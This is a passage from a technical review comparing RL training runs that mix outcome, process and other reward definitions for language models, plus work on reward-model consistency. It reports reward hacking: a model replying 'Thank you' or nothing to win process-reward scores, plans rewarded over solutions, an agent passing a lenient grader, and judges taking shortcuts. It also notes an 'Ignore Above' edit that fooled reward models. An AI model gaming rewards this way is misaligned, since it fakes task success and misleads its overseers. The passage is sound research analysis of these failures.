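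The Princeton team saw the same pattern when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

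A correct verdict with a flawed critique is a mediocre response in this sense. If every example has a human critique and λ is 1, it receives half the reward of the best response. With split rewards, it receives two thirds as much on average, so training pushes the judge away from it less strongly, which could well delay improvement in the critiques.

But a delay would not by itself make split rewards score lower than outcome rewards alone. The benchmarks measure verdicts, so a judge that is stuck giving right verdicts with flawed critiques loses no points for the critiques. Outcome rewards don't push the judge towards better critiques either, so a stalled split run should score about the same as an outcome-only run.

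Such a tie is plausible because the experiment lasted only 150 steps. Even with critiques on all the data, training with the judge took about 70 steps to outperform outcome-only training. With half the bonus, it might have taken much longer, perhaps most of the run.

### Opposing updates and noisy updates

Two training signals can conflict badly enough to make a training run fail. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined a sparse outcome reward, which gives one number for the whole response, with dense distillation, in which a teacher model provides a target for every token. If a response is correct, the reward makes all its tokens more likely, including some for which the teacher prefers an alternative. The two signals conflicted at about 40% of token positions.

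The main cause of failure was a difference in size. The reward gradient was as much as 13,000 times as large as the teacher's. If the two signals have equal weight and the reward gradient is κ times as large, then to a first approximation an update takes the model further from the teacher when

$$\cos\varphi < -\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If they are the same size, this can't happen, because a cosine is never below −1. If κ is 5,000, a cosine of −0.0003 is enough, so the slightest disagreement lets the reward undo what the teacher has taught. Jiang and colleagues call this magnitude drowning. In one of their settings, a small model learning primary-school mathematics, the methods that simply added the two signals together collapsed by step 500. Simple addition worked in settings with less imbalance. The change came at a ratio of around 5,000, though they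 warn that this isn't a universal threshold.

GRPO makes an imbalance of that kind unlikely in the split run. It rescales the rewards in every group that has any variation, so the advantages have the same overall size in both halves. The advantages also largely agree, with a correlation of 0.87 between those with and without the critique bonus for the eight judgements in the worked example. The correlation is positive for any group that contains both right and wrong verdicts, because both definitions penalise the wrong ones. Similar advantages don't guarantee similar gradients, but they make it hard to explain why the gradients would consistently oppose each other.

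The two reward definitions could still conflict in one way. Outcome rewards do not depend on the quality of a critique, but outcome-only training made judges' reasons worse in *R-Align* and other studies, presumably because the judges found easier ways to reach the right verdict. Half of the data might therefore have trained the judge to take shortcuts while the other half trained it to follow the annotators' reasons. If a judge does well with either method but badly with a blend of the two, split rewards could perform worse than applying either reward definition to all of the data.

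This is probably the most defensible version of the consistency explanation, since it doesn't require the rewards to disagree about which judgement is better. But it is speculative. No published result shows that a blend of the two methods is worse than either alone, and a judge that reasons well on some comparisons and takes shortcuts on others might still perform well.

A first test for interference would be to compare the gradients from the two halves of the training set. The test needs a control, because gradients sometimes conflict even between two batches scored with the same reward. For robots trained on one reward, Nauman and colleagues found conflict in 9% of comparisons between separate batches scored with that reward, and in 51% of comparisons between the main reward and an alternative. When they trained on several rewards, the figures fell to 4% and 7%, respectively. Conflict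 at the start of training may therefore fade as the model learns to accommodate both rewards.

Extra noise is easier to rule out. In the example, a flawed critique has an advantage of −0.30 or +0.58, depending on which half its comparison belongs to. The average is +0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the noise in a single comparison is much larger than the signal. But if all 256 comparisons in a batch resembled the example, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03, and the signal would be clear within a single update. The number of labelled comparisons in a batch also varies little, since random sampling would usually keep it within 16 of the expected 128.

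Real comparisons are more varied than this, but that variety affects every arm. Split rewards add only a little noise of their own.

### Chance

Chance could produce a gap of up to two points if separate runs vary enough. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three outcome-only runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent with different random seeds, which succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models trained on programming problems, and less than 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models. Wang's judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are closer in size to the smaller models, but their scores are averaged over seven benchmarks and may vary less than a score on one.

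If each run varies by one point, the difference between two runs varies by about 1.4 points. Two equally good methods would then show a gap in a given direction of at least one point about 24% of the time and at least two points about 8% of the time.

Split rewards did worse for both base models, which makes luck a less likely explanation. If the two results were independent, a gap of at least one point in both would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and a gap of at least two points in both less than 1% of the time. A smaller gap would be unremarkable, because split rewards would do worse for both models a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

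The two results may not be fully independent. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation between agent training runs. Most of the variation came from the choice of data sample and from differences that neither the seed nor the sample explained. If Wang's group used the same random halves for both judges, an unlucky split could have lowered both scores. If MetaRM also used those halves, its good results are evidence against this explanation.

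Chance is a more plausible explanation if learning was also slow. A weak critique bonus might have produced no measurable benefit by step 150, leaving split rewards level with outcome rewards, and a little bad luck would then put them behind. This explanation doesn't require any conflict between the two halves. It fits a gap of less than a point well but a gap of two points in both models poorly, so the unpublished outcome-only scores would help in judging it.

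Repeating the runs would answer the question more directly than any gradient analysis. With a standard deviation of one point, about six runs per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap at the 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point gap with the same probability would take about 17 runs per arm.

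## Other training runs that reward different prompts differently

Developers often train one model on prompts with different reward definitions. For example, a correct answer to a maths problem might earn a point, while a reward model scores a response to a request for travel advice. If mixing definitions were harmful in itself, it should harm these runs too. In most published cases, mixing helped or made little difference, although few of them closely resemble the experiment in which split rewards did worse than outcome rewards alone.

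### A verifier for maths and a reward model for chat

The cleanest comparison is in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). Yin, Fu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts, half of them competition maths problems and half open-ended chat requests. In one version, a reward model scored all the responses. In another, the reward model scored only the chat responses, and a verifier gave 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm and the number of training steps stayed the same.

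Splitting prompts between a verifier and a reward model is only analogous to splitting them between outcome and process rewards. The verifier gives an outcome reward, but the reward model scores the whole response, and most chat responses have no final answer to separate from the work. On maths problems, the reward model's input includes the reasoning as well as the answer, but it was trained on preferences between whole responses, not on step labels. The maths prompts also ask for a final answer in a box, so the model being trained could easily tell the two kinds of prompt apart, whereas the judge in Wang's experiment had no such clue.

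Yin's group trained the version with one reward model twice, with different random seeds, and the version with two rewards once:

| Benchmark | Reward model for everything, run 1 | Reward model for everything, run 2 | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 80.6 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 14.4 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 56.6 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
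| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 52.5 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Arena-Hard (harder conversation) | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |

The study's main comparison is with run 2, where adding the verifier gains 2.4 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on AIME. Run 1 scores almost as high as the verifier version on MATH500 and higher on AIME, so the benefit for maths could easily be chance. The loss on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to chance, because it is 6.0 to 7.5 points and the two seeds differ by only 1.5. Across all nine benchmarks in the study, the version with two rewards averages 55.1, compared with 55.1 and 55.5 for the two runs with one reward model.

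The two rewards may not have interfered with each other, despite the loss on AlpacaEval. Yin's group also trained a model on about 3,000 chat prompts and no maths. This model and the model with two rewards each learned from about 30,700 chat responses, and they scored 46.4 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval, respectively. The maths problems and their verifier therefore seem to have had no effect on the model's chat performance. The maths training also remained effective, since the model with two rewards matched one trained only on maths with a verifier (79.8 on MATH500 and 14.3 on AIME), although it was trained on half as many maths responses.

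The version with one reward model probably did better on AlpacaEval because training with a reward model improves conversational ability even when the prompts are maths problems. In runs on maths alone, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.9 to 34.3.

### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The Riverside runs used PPO with one response per prompt. Unlike GRPO, PPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so the units of the reward matter.

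Suppose a reward model scores two responses to a chat prompt 30 and 10. The gap of 20 is twenty times the gap between a right and a wrong maths answer, so chat prompts would dominate the updates. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 whenever they combined it with a verifier, which would shrink this gap to 1.

The divisor sets how much each kind of prompt counts, and the paper reports results for only one value. A smaller divisor would have given more weight to chat, and might have raised the AlpacaEval score but lowered maths performance. The runs with one reward and with two therefore differ in the balance between kinds of prompt as well as in the reward definition.

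Another of their mixtures did poorly partway through training but later recovered, so a shorter experiment could have made the damage look lasting. It combined chat prompts with questions from many academic subjects, mostly science and engineering, and a small verifier model checked the answers to those questions. A third of the way through training, the model scored 10.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.6 for a model trained only on the academic questions and 42.4 for one trained only on chat. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 46.3, while the other two scored above 81.

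Two thirds of the way through training, the mixture had recovered to 39.5 on AlpacaEval and 80.5 on HumanEval. A team that stopped early would have concluded that the two rewards together were worse than either alone. Wang's group compared their judges after 150 steps, so a temporary lag may also explain their result. However, the mixture was tested in a single run, and its MBPP score stayed normal throughout the drop on the other benchmarks, so part of that drop may have come from how the model formatted its responses.

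### One reward after the other

Developers can also keep two rewards apart by training in stages. Yin's group tried this with 5,000 prompts and a full-length run for each stage, so total training was twice as long as for the mixtures.

Training on maths with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave the best MATH500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter models, 83.2. The resulting model also scored high on Arena-Hard, at 80.3, but it scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for a model that went straight to the same chat stage. The earlier maths training apparently limited what the model learned from chat.

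When the order was reversed, the maths stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. When the second stage used the academic questions instead, the score fell by only 0.8 points. Both second stages rewarded correct answers, so the switch from a reward model to a verifier can't explain the larger loss by itself. The narrow range of the maths prompts probably mattered more.

Training in stages keeps two reward definitions out of the same update, but the later stage can undo some of what the model learned in the earlier one. Each sequence of stages also had twice as much training, so its better scores don't show that separating the rewards helps.

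### Process rewards everywhere and answer checks on a tenth

A maths experiment in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) looks much more like Wang's. Models were trained on about 8,000 problems with a method called PURE. A process reward model scored the steps of every solution. For a random tenth of the problems, about 800, a verifier also checked the final answer. The other 7,200 had only process rewards.

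The rewards were therefore split at random within one dataset, as they were for Wang's judges. Here the outcome rewards covered only part of the data, whereas for Wang's judges the process rewards did.

The split did better than either reward alone on all three models they trained. The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Untrained | Process rewards only | Outcome rewards only | Process rewards everywhere, outcome rewards on a tenth |
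|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the split model's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The split model solved 33 of them, and the others solved 24 each. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to about 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but stays at about 2.5 points on the other two models. The 49.3% average for process rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to be an error, because the five scores beside it average 48.3%.

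There are other reasons for caution. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run and no repeats with other seeds. They also used half the learning rate for the runs with only process rewards. The six figures for Qwen2.5-7B with only process rewards appear again in a separate test, where they are labelled as the split version, so one of the labels may be wrong. The results still suggest a modest benefit from the split and show no sign of the harm that Wang's group saw.

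#### How PURE scores a solution

PURE treats a solution as being only as good as its worst step. The more usual approach adds up the scores of the steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the sum is 1.2, and the solution looks good despite the serious error at the end. PURE multiplies each step's score $r_i$ by a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

and adds up the results. With the setting of $T = 0.1$ that the researchers chose, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, so this solution gets about −0.5.

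This choice mattered far more than the split. With summed scores, training collapsed at about step 25, whether or not a verifier checked some of the answers. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. In one example, summing encouraged the model to write promising plans, which scored well, and discouraged it from attempting the solution, where it made mistakes.

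PURE also keeps the two rewards apart when it computes the advantage:

$$A = (\text{outcome reward} - \text{outcome baseline}) + (\text{process return} - \text{process baseline})$$

The process return of a token is the sum of the weighted step scores from that token on. The outcome baseline is the average outcome reward of the other rollouts for the same problem, a leave-one-out method called RLOO. If a problem has no known answer, the outcome part is zero.

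Adding an answer check therefore doesn't change the process part of the advantage. For Wang's judges, by contrast, the two scores were combined before GRPO normalised them, so a bonus for some critiques changed the advantage of every judgement in the group. PURE's main version also doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so its expected update is the same as if every problem had a process reward plus an answer check worth a tenth as much.

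The researchers also tried a GRPO version that divided each reward by its own standard deviation. On Qwen2.5-7B, it performed about as well as the main version for the first 150 steps.

#### Why a few answer checks helped

With process rewards alone, the model eventually learned to earn high rewards without solving the problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this began at step 270, when process rewards rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you", or with nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow.

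A verifier gives such a reply no reward. Checking a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable, presumably because the model could not distinguish the checked problems from the others.

This suggests one reason Cheng's split helped and Wang's didn't. Step scores covered all of Cheng's data, and the answer checks corrected a serious weakness in them. Wang's judges already received the reward that was harder to cheat on every comparison, so the critique scores had less to correct. PURE therefore doesn't rule out harm from adding process rewards to part of a dataset, though it does show that a random split between reward definitions doesn't always damage training.

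The balance between the rewards may matter. When Cheng's group doubled the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. They attribute the collapse to long, repetitive solutions that the verifier marked as correct, but don't show that the doubling was responsible. They also didn't train a version with both rewards on all 8,000 problems, which would have shown whether the split did worse than a consistent combined reward.

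### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, chooses the reward according to how the model has just performed. For each maths problem, the model writes eight solutions and a verifier checks them:

- If some are right and some are wrong, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO with the verifier's outcome rewards.
- If all eight are wrong, it uses step scores from a process reward model.
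- If all eight are right, it uses neither, since the model has already solved the problem.

The same good steps can thus be rewarded at one point in training and penalized at another. Suppose a solution starts well but ends with a wrong answer. If the other seven solutions in its group are also wrong, its good steps can get a positive advantage. If one of the seven is right, the whole solution gets an advantage of −0.38. A problem can switch from step scores to outcome rewards as soon as the model first solves it.

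VeriGate's rewards are therefore inconsistent. But the step scores apply only where the model would learn nothing from outcome rewards, so the two never conflict within a group. Such cases aren't rare. After a full pass of ordinary GRPO through the MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt on 40% of them.

On six maths benchmarks, that model averaged 24.8% with outcome rewards, 21.7% with step scores on every problem, and 27.8% with VeriGate. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements, which a benchmark with a low starting score can inflate. One benchmark accounts for about two of the smaller model's three points of improvement. A version of GRPO that used only outcome rewards and didn't divide by the standard deviation scored 26.6%, 1.2 points below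 VeriGate.

Agrawal's group also tried using the same reward formula on every problem, adding the outcome reward, with various weights, to every step score. Giving the outcome reward more weight did not consistently improve the model and made it worse on some benchmarks. Applying the formula consistently was evidently not enough to make that combination work.

### Balancing datasets with different rewards

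One reward rarely suits all the tasks that a long-document model must do. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set of 22,965 examples with nine reward functions. Questions about a single fact required an exact match, ranking tasks gave partial credit for a nearly correct order, and summaries were scored on their overlap with a reference. Training with ordinary GRPO on a random 8,000 of these examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on long-document benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2.

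The model improved a lot even though its training used nine reward definitions. No comparison run used a single definition for every prompt, so the result can't show whether the variety increased or reduced the improvement.

#### Balanced sampling and per-dataset scaling

A more practical worry in such mixtures is that some datasets will drown out others. One reward might vary only between 0.4 and 0.6 while another jumps between 0 and 1. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) introduced two remedies for a long-document model. Balanced sampling puts the same number of examples from each type of task into every batch. Per-dataset advantage scaling changes the divisor in the GRPO formula:

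$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards for that task or dataset}}$$

Every prompt from a dataset has the same divisor in a given batch, unlike in ordinary GRPO. Small differences between rollouts therefore stay small, but a dataset with a wide range of rewards no longer dominates the rest.

In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO averaged 56.1. Balanced sampling raised the average to 56.9, and adding the new divisor raised it to 58.6. One benchmark, on finding the right passage in long conversations, accounted for about 2.1 points of the 2.6-point total gain. Training also became steadier, and response length grew less.

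In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both remedies on a mixture of eight datasets with 14,069 examples. Their usual reward was the share of words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer, but this didn't work for two of the datasets. On questions comparing several people or things, a model could get full credit by listing every candidate. On maths problems, it could lose credit for writing the right number in a different form. For those two datasets, a language model judged the answers instead.

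A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 before training. After 50 steps with the mixed rewards, it averaged 56.1 without the two remedies and 57.6 with them. The researchers removed both remedies at once, so the effect of each is unknown.

Xu's group also trained on parts of the mixture, which gives some idea of what happens when different rewards meet:

| Training data | Reward | Average score |
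|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Word overlap | 55.8 |
| Maths reasoning | Judge | 56.9 |
| Combining evidence | Word overlap or judge, depending on the dataset | 56.4 |
| Retrieval and maths reasoning | Both | 57.5 |
| Combining evidence and maths reasoning | Both | 56.0 |
| All three | Both | 57.6 |

Retrieval and maths reasoning had entirely different rewards, and together they did better than either alone. Evidence and maths reasoning together did slightly worse than either alone, the same pattern Wang's group found. However, the shortfall is under a point, and chance is enough to explain it because these were single runs of 50 steps. The full mixture scored highest.

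Lv's group measured how well the new divisor balances a mixture. They calculated the average size of the advantages for each of their nine tasks, then the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across tasks. It was 0.54 with no divisor, 0.34 with ordinary GRPO and 0.18 with a separate divisor for each task. They also gave more weight to rare successes on hard prompts. The two changes together raised the average score from 62.2 to 63.0, a small gain compared with the nine points from ordinary GRPO.

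#### What scaling can't fix

Per-dataset scaling would probably not have fixed the problem for the judges with split rewards. Suppose the comparisons with and without human critiques count as two datasets, and every group resembles the worked example in the previous section. The divisors would then be the same as in ordinary GRPO, so a right verdict with a flawed critique would still have a negative advantage in one dataset and a positive advantage in the other.

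Dividing an advantage by a positive number changes its size but not its sign, so scaling can stop one dataset from dominating another in training but can't make their rewards favour the same responses.

*QwenLong-L1.5* also reports a failed attempt to mix training data. The team wanted the model to read some documents in a single pass and to handle others by managing a memory of what it had read. Training on both together caused "considerable damage" to efficiency and stability, so they trained a separate model for memory management and merged it with the main one. They give no scores for the failed mixture. The two kinds of work differ in much more than their rewards, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of mixing reward definitions.

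### Mixing tasks within each update

How developers arrange tasks during training can matter more than how the tasks' rewards differ. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter agents, models that use software tools over many steps. The agents trained on office tasks, code repair, operating a computer through text commands, and adding features to software.

Each type of task had its own reward rules. A code repair earned 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. An office task earned partial credit up to a score of 0.7 and full credit above that. Running out of time or space reduced the reward to zero on office tasks, but by only 20% on the other types.

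The team tested two ways of arranging the tasks, starting from the same partly trained model. Each update used 32 tasks with eight attempts at each. In the alternating version, all 32 tasks were of one type, and the updates rotated through the types. In the mixed version, each update had eight tasks of each type.

The reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25 with alternation, because the agent could no longer use its tools properly, but remained stable with mixing. Both versions used the same four reward definitions, so differences among those definitions can't have caused the collapse on their own.

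Zhang and colleagues suspect that a delay in their system is the cause. To save time, the system collects new attempts while it trains on earlier ones, so the attempts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. With alternation, three updates on other tasks separate one office update from the next, and the model may have changed too much since the copy that produced the office attempts. They didn't test this explanation, and they report one run of each version.

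Fixed quotas for each type of task didn't fully solve the problem. In an earlier stage of training, the office reward collapsed repeatedly, partly because the language model grading the work was too lenient about invalid tool use. Stricter checks, shorter limits and a score of zero for malformed tool calls kept the reward stable for the next 100 steps.

Training on several types of task together also seemed to help with each one. On a test of office work, the agent trained this way had a best score of 80.3%, compared with 76.5% for an agent trained on the same number of office tasks and nothing else. Across five benchmarks, the complete training raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 43.6 to 60.1, but code repair rose only from 67.4% to 68.6%.

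The arrangement of the data is unlikely to have caused the problem with Wang's judges. The two halves were random, so ordinary shuffling would have put comparisons from both into nearly every update.

### How the cases compare

Only PURE and VeriGate mix process and outcome rewards for the same kind of task, and only PURE assigns them at random. In the other cases, the prompt usually indicated what kind of response would be rewarded. Those cases show that one model can learn from several reward definitions, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when similar prompts are rewarded differently.

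| Training run | What differed between the parts | Algorithm | Scaling | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Outcome rewards everywhere, critique scores on a random half | GRPO | By the spread on each prompt | Hurt: worse than outcome rewards alone |
| Yin and colleagues | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | PPO | Reward model's scores divided by 20 | About even overall, with a loss on AlpacaEval |
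| Cheng and colleagues (PURE) | Process rewards everywhere, answer checks on a random tenth | RLOO | Separate baselines, no division | Helped: better than either reward alone |
| Agrawal and colleagues (VeriGate) | Step scores only when all eight answers were wrong | GRPO | By the spread on each prompt | Helped, by a small margin |
| *QwenLong-L1.5* | Single-pass reading and memory management | Modified GRPO | By the spread for each task | Hurt stability, no scores given |
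| Lv and colleagues | Nine reward functions for nine tasks | GRPO, then a modified version | By prompt, then by task | Large gain over the untrained model, no single-reward comparison |
| Xu and colleagues | Word overlap or a judge, depending on the dataset | GRPO | By the spread for each dataset | Mostly helped, with one combination slightly worse than its parts |
| Zhang and colleagues (Maco-RL) | Separate reward rules for four types of task | RLOO | No division, fixed quota for each type | Helped within each update, but alternating tasks led to collapse |

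## Reward inconsistency in reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF researchers wrote about reward inconsistency more than two years before Wang's experiment, but they used the term differently. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) studies reward models that fail to detect small prompt changes that call for a different response. Such a reward model can train a chatbot to answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

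### Similar prompts with different answers

Shen's group built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of prompts that share most of their wording but need different answers. One pair consists of a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the same question about additive models (red, green and blue).

The pairs come from four datasets: questions from the website StackExchange, translation, summaries, and paraphrases of tweets. A language model converted each prompt to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the prompts were close in wording but not equivalent. They treated the response people had preferred for each prompt as its correct answer.

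For prompts $I_A$ and $I_B$ with correct answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, the test gives two scores:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \text{share of pairs where } R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_A, r_B)$$

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \text{share of pairs where } R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_B, r_A)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. The first is response consistency, which keeps the prompt fixed. Given the question about subtractive models, "cyan, magenta and yellow" should score higher than "red, green and blue". The second is instruction consistency, which keeps the response fixed. "Cyan, magenta and yellow" should score higher as an answer to the subtractive question than to the additive one.

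Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, one for each dataset, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. Random guessing would score 50% on both. Humans scored 82.8% and 81.7%, but these are rough estimates because they come from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples.

The same reward models chose the preferred response in 75.6% of ordinary test pairs, so they had learned something about quality. But an ordinary pair contains a better and a worse answer to one question, and a model can often tell them apart without relying much on the question. In Contrast Instructions, both responses are good answers, but to different questions, so the model has to use the question to choose between them.

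### Why the two scores differ in importance

Reward model training does little to encourage instruction consistency. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the colour answers:

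| Prompt | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive models | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Additive models | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The reward model ranks the responses correctly for both prompts, but it scores "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher under the wrong prompt (2.5) than under the right one (2.0), which is a failure of instruction consistency. Subtracting 2 from both scores in the bottom row would fix this, but the training loss is the same with or without that change.

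An error that adds the same constant to all of a prompt's scores does little harm in reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which removes the constant completely, and PPO's value function removes it to the extent that it predicts the constant correctly. Errors in response consistency remain, because they change which of a prompt's rollouts scores highest.

Scores do need to be comparable across prompts when developers use them to select training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score (estimated from separate responses) didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale for all six of the main reward models they tested.

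### ConvexDA and RewardFusion

Shen's group proposed two remedies. ConvexDA changes the training data without adding to it:

1. For each training example, replace words in the two responses with synonyms, and repeat this to make five altered versions.
2. Convert the original and altered responses to vectors with 768 numbers each.
3. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions, so that each version becomes a point on a plane.
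4. Draw the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.
5. Choose a version at one of the corners and train on it in place of the original.

The corner versions differ most from the rest, so training on them exposes the reward model to more varied wording for the same number of examples. ConvexDA rewords only the responses, even though the test measures how well the reward model distinguishes between prompts.

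RewardFusion leaves training alone and changes how the finished reward model scores a response:

1. Search the training data for examples with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the new prompt and response.
2. Score the new response and the retrieved examples with the reward model.
3. Take an average of the scores, weighted by similarity.

For example, suppose a new response scores 0.4 and the search finds two close matches, one with a score of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.97 and the other with a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.96. The final score is

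$$\frac{1 \times 0.4 + 0.97 \times 1.0 + 0.96 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.97 + 0.96} = 0.73$$

An odd score for one wording then matters less, provided that the reward model scores the neighbours more accurately.

Both remedies helped a little. The table also includes reward models that Shen's group trained on extra examples in the same format as the test.

| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary test pairs |
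|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| With ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% | 75.8% |
| With both | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on contrast examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | not tested |

Direct training helped most, but the reward models still performed far worse than people. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by only one point, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed most of the change.

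### The effect on a chatbot

To test whether a more consistent reward model produces a better chatbot, Shen and colleagues used PPO to train two chatbots to answer StackExchange questions. Both started from LLaMA-7B and had the same preliminary training, but one learned from a standard reward model and the other from a more consistent one. Human raters then judged their answers to 500 questions, giving 100% for yes, 50% for partly or unsure, and 0% for no.

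| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn (out of 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (out of 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |

MT-Bench is a set of test conversations that GPT-4 grades. The raters also preferred the second chatbot's answers more often in direct comparisons. When one user asked whether "lemonade" is a countable noun, the first chatbot said it isn't, then recommended a sentence that asks for "a lemonade". The second explained that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade.

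The gain in usefulness is statistically significant across questions (p < 0.01), but each chatbot comes from a single training run, so the test doesn't account for variation between runs. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the better reward model, which trained on contrast examples according to the main text but used ConvexDA according to an appendix. On StackExchange, contrast examples raised response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9%, while ConvexDA raised it only to 53.1%. If the appendix is right, a very small improvement in consistency produced a surprisingly large gain in usefulness. If the main text is right, the reward model also had extra training data, which could have helped in ways other than improving consistency.

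### How newer reward models do

Newer reward models usually score a response higher under its own prompt than under an unrelated one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and four random ones. Their six main models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave the highest score under the correct prompt for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% for guessing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 99%. The loss doesn't require this ability, so the models must have acquired it from their data or from the language models they were built on.

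Random prompts are much easier to rule out than the near-duplicates in Contrast Instructions. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a closer test of the same skill. Zhou and Li took 1,097 tasks and had language models write four responses to each in different styles. A language model then wrote four prompts per task, each making a different response the best choice. For a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a community workshop for teenagers.

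Of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, preferring the better-suited response in 70% of them. It picked the best of the four responses 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had scored 99% in the test with random prompts. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning, the model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Much larger models did no better. Qwen3-235B, when asked to rank all four responses at once, was about as accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time.

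The benchmark has no human score for comparison, and language models wrote the prompts and responses, so a perfect score may not be achievable. Differences in style are also subtler than the difference between right and wrong answers.

Other edits can mislead reward models badly. *reWordBench* (2025) changes test examples in ways that should not affect which response is better. Adding quotation marks had little effect, but an edit called "Ignore Above" cut the accuracy of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B from 87% to 44%, worse than guessing. The same edit lowered an older Skywork model's accuracy by only nine points.

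In mathematics, reward models seem to rely more on the solution than on the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question barely affected how well they chose the best of several solutions, while replacing it with a different one worsened their choices the most. A scorer that mainly checks whether the text is consistent would behave this way. It would detect an obviously mismatched question but could miss a small change in what is asked.

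### Disagreement between separately trained reward models

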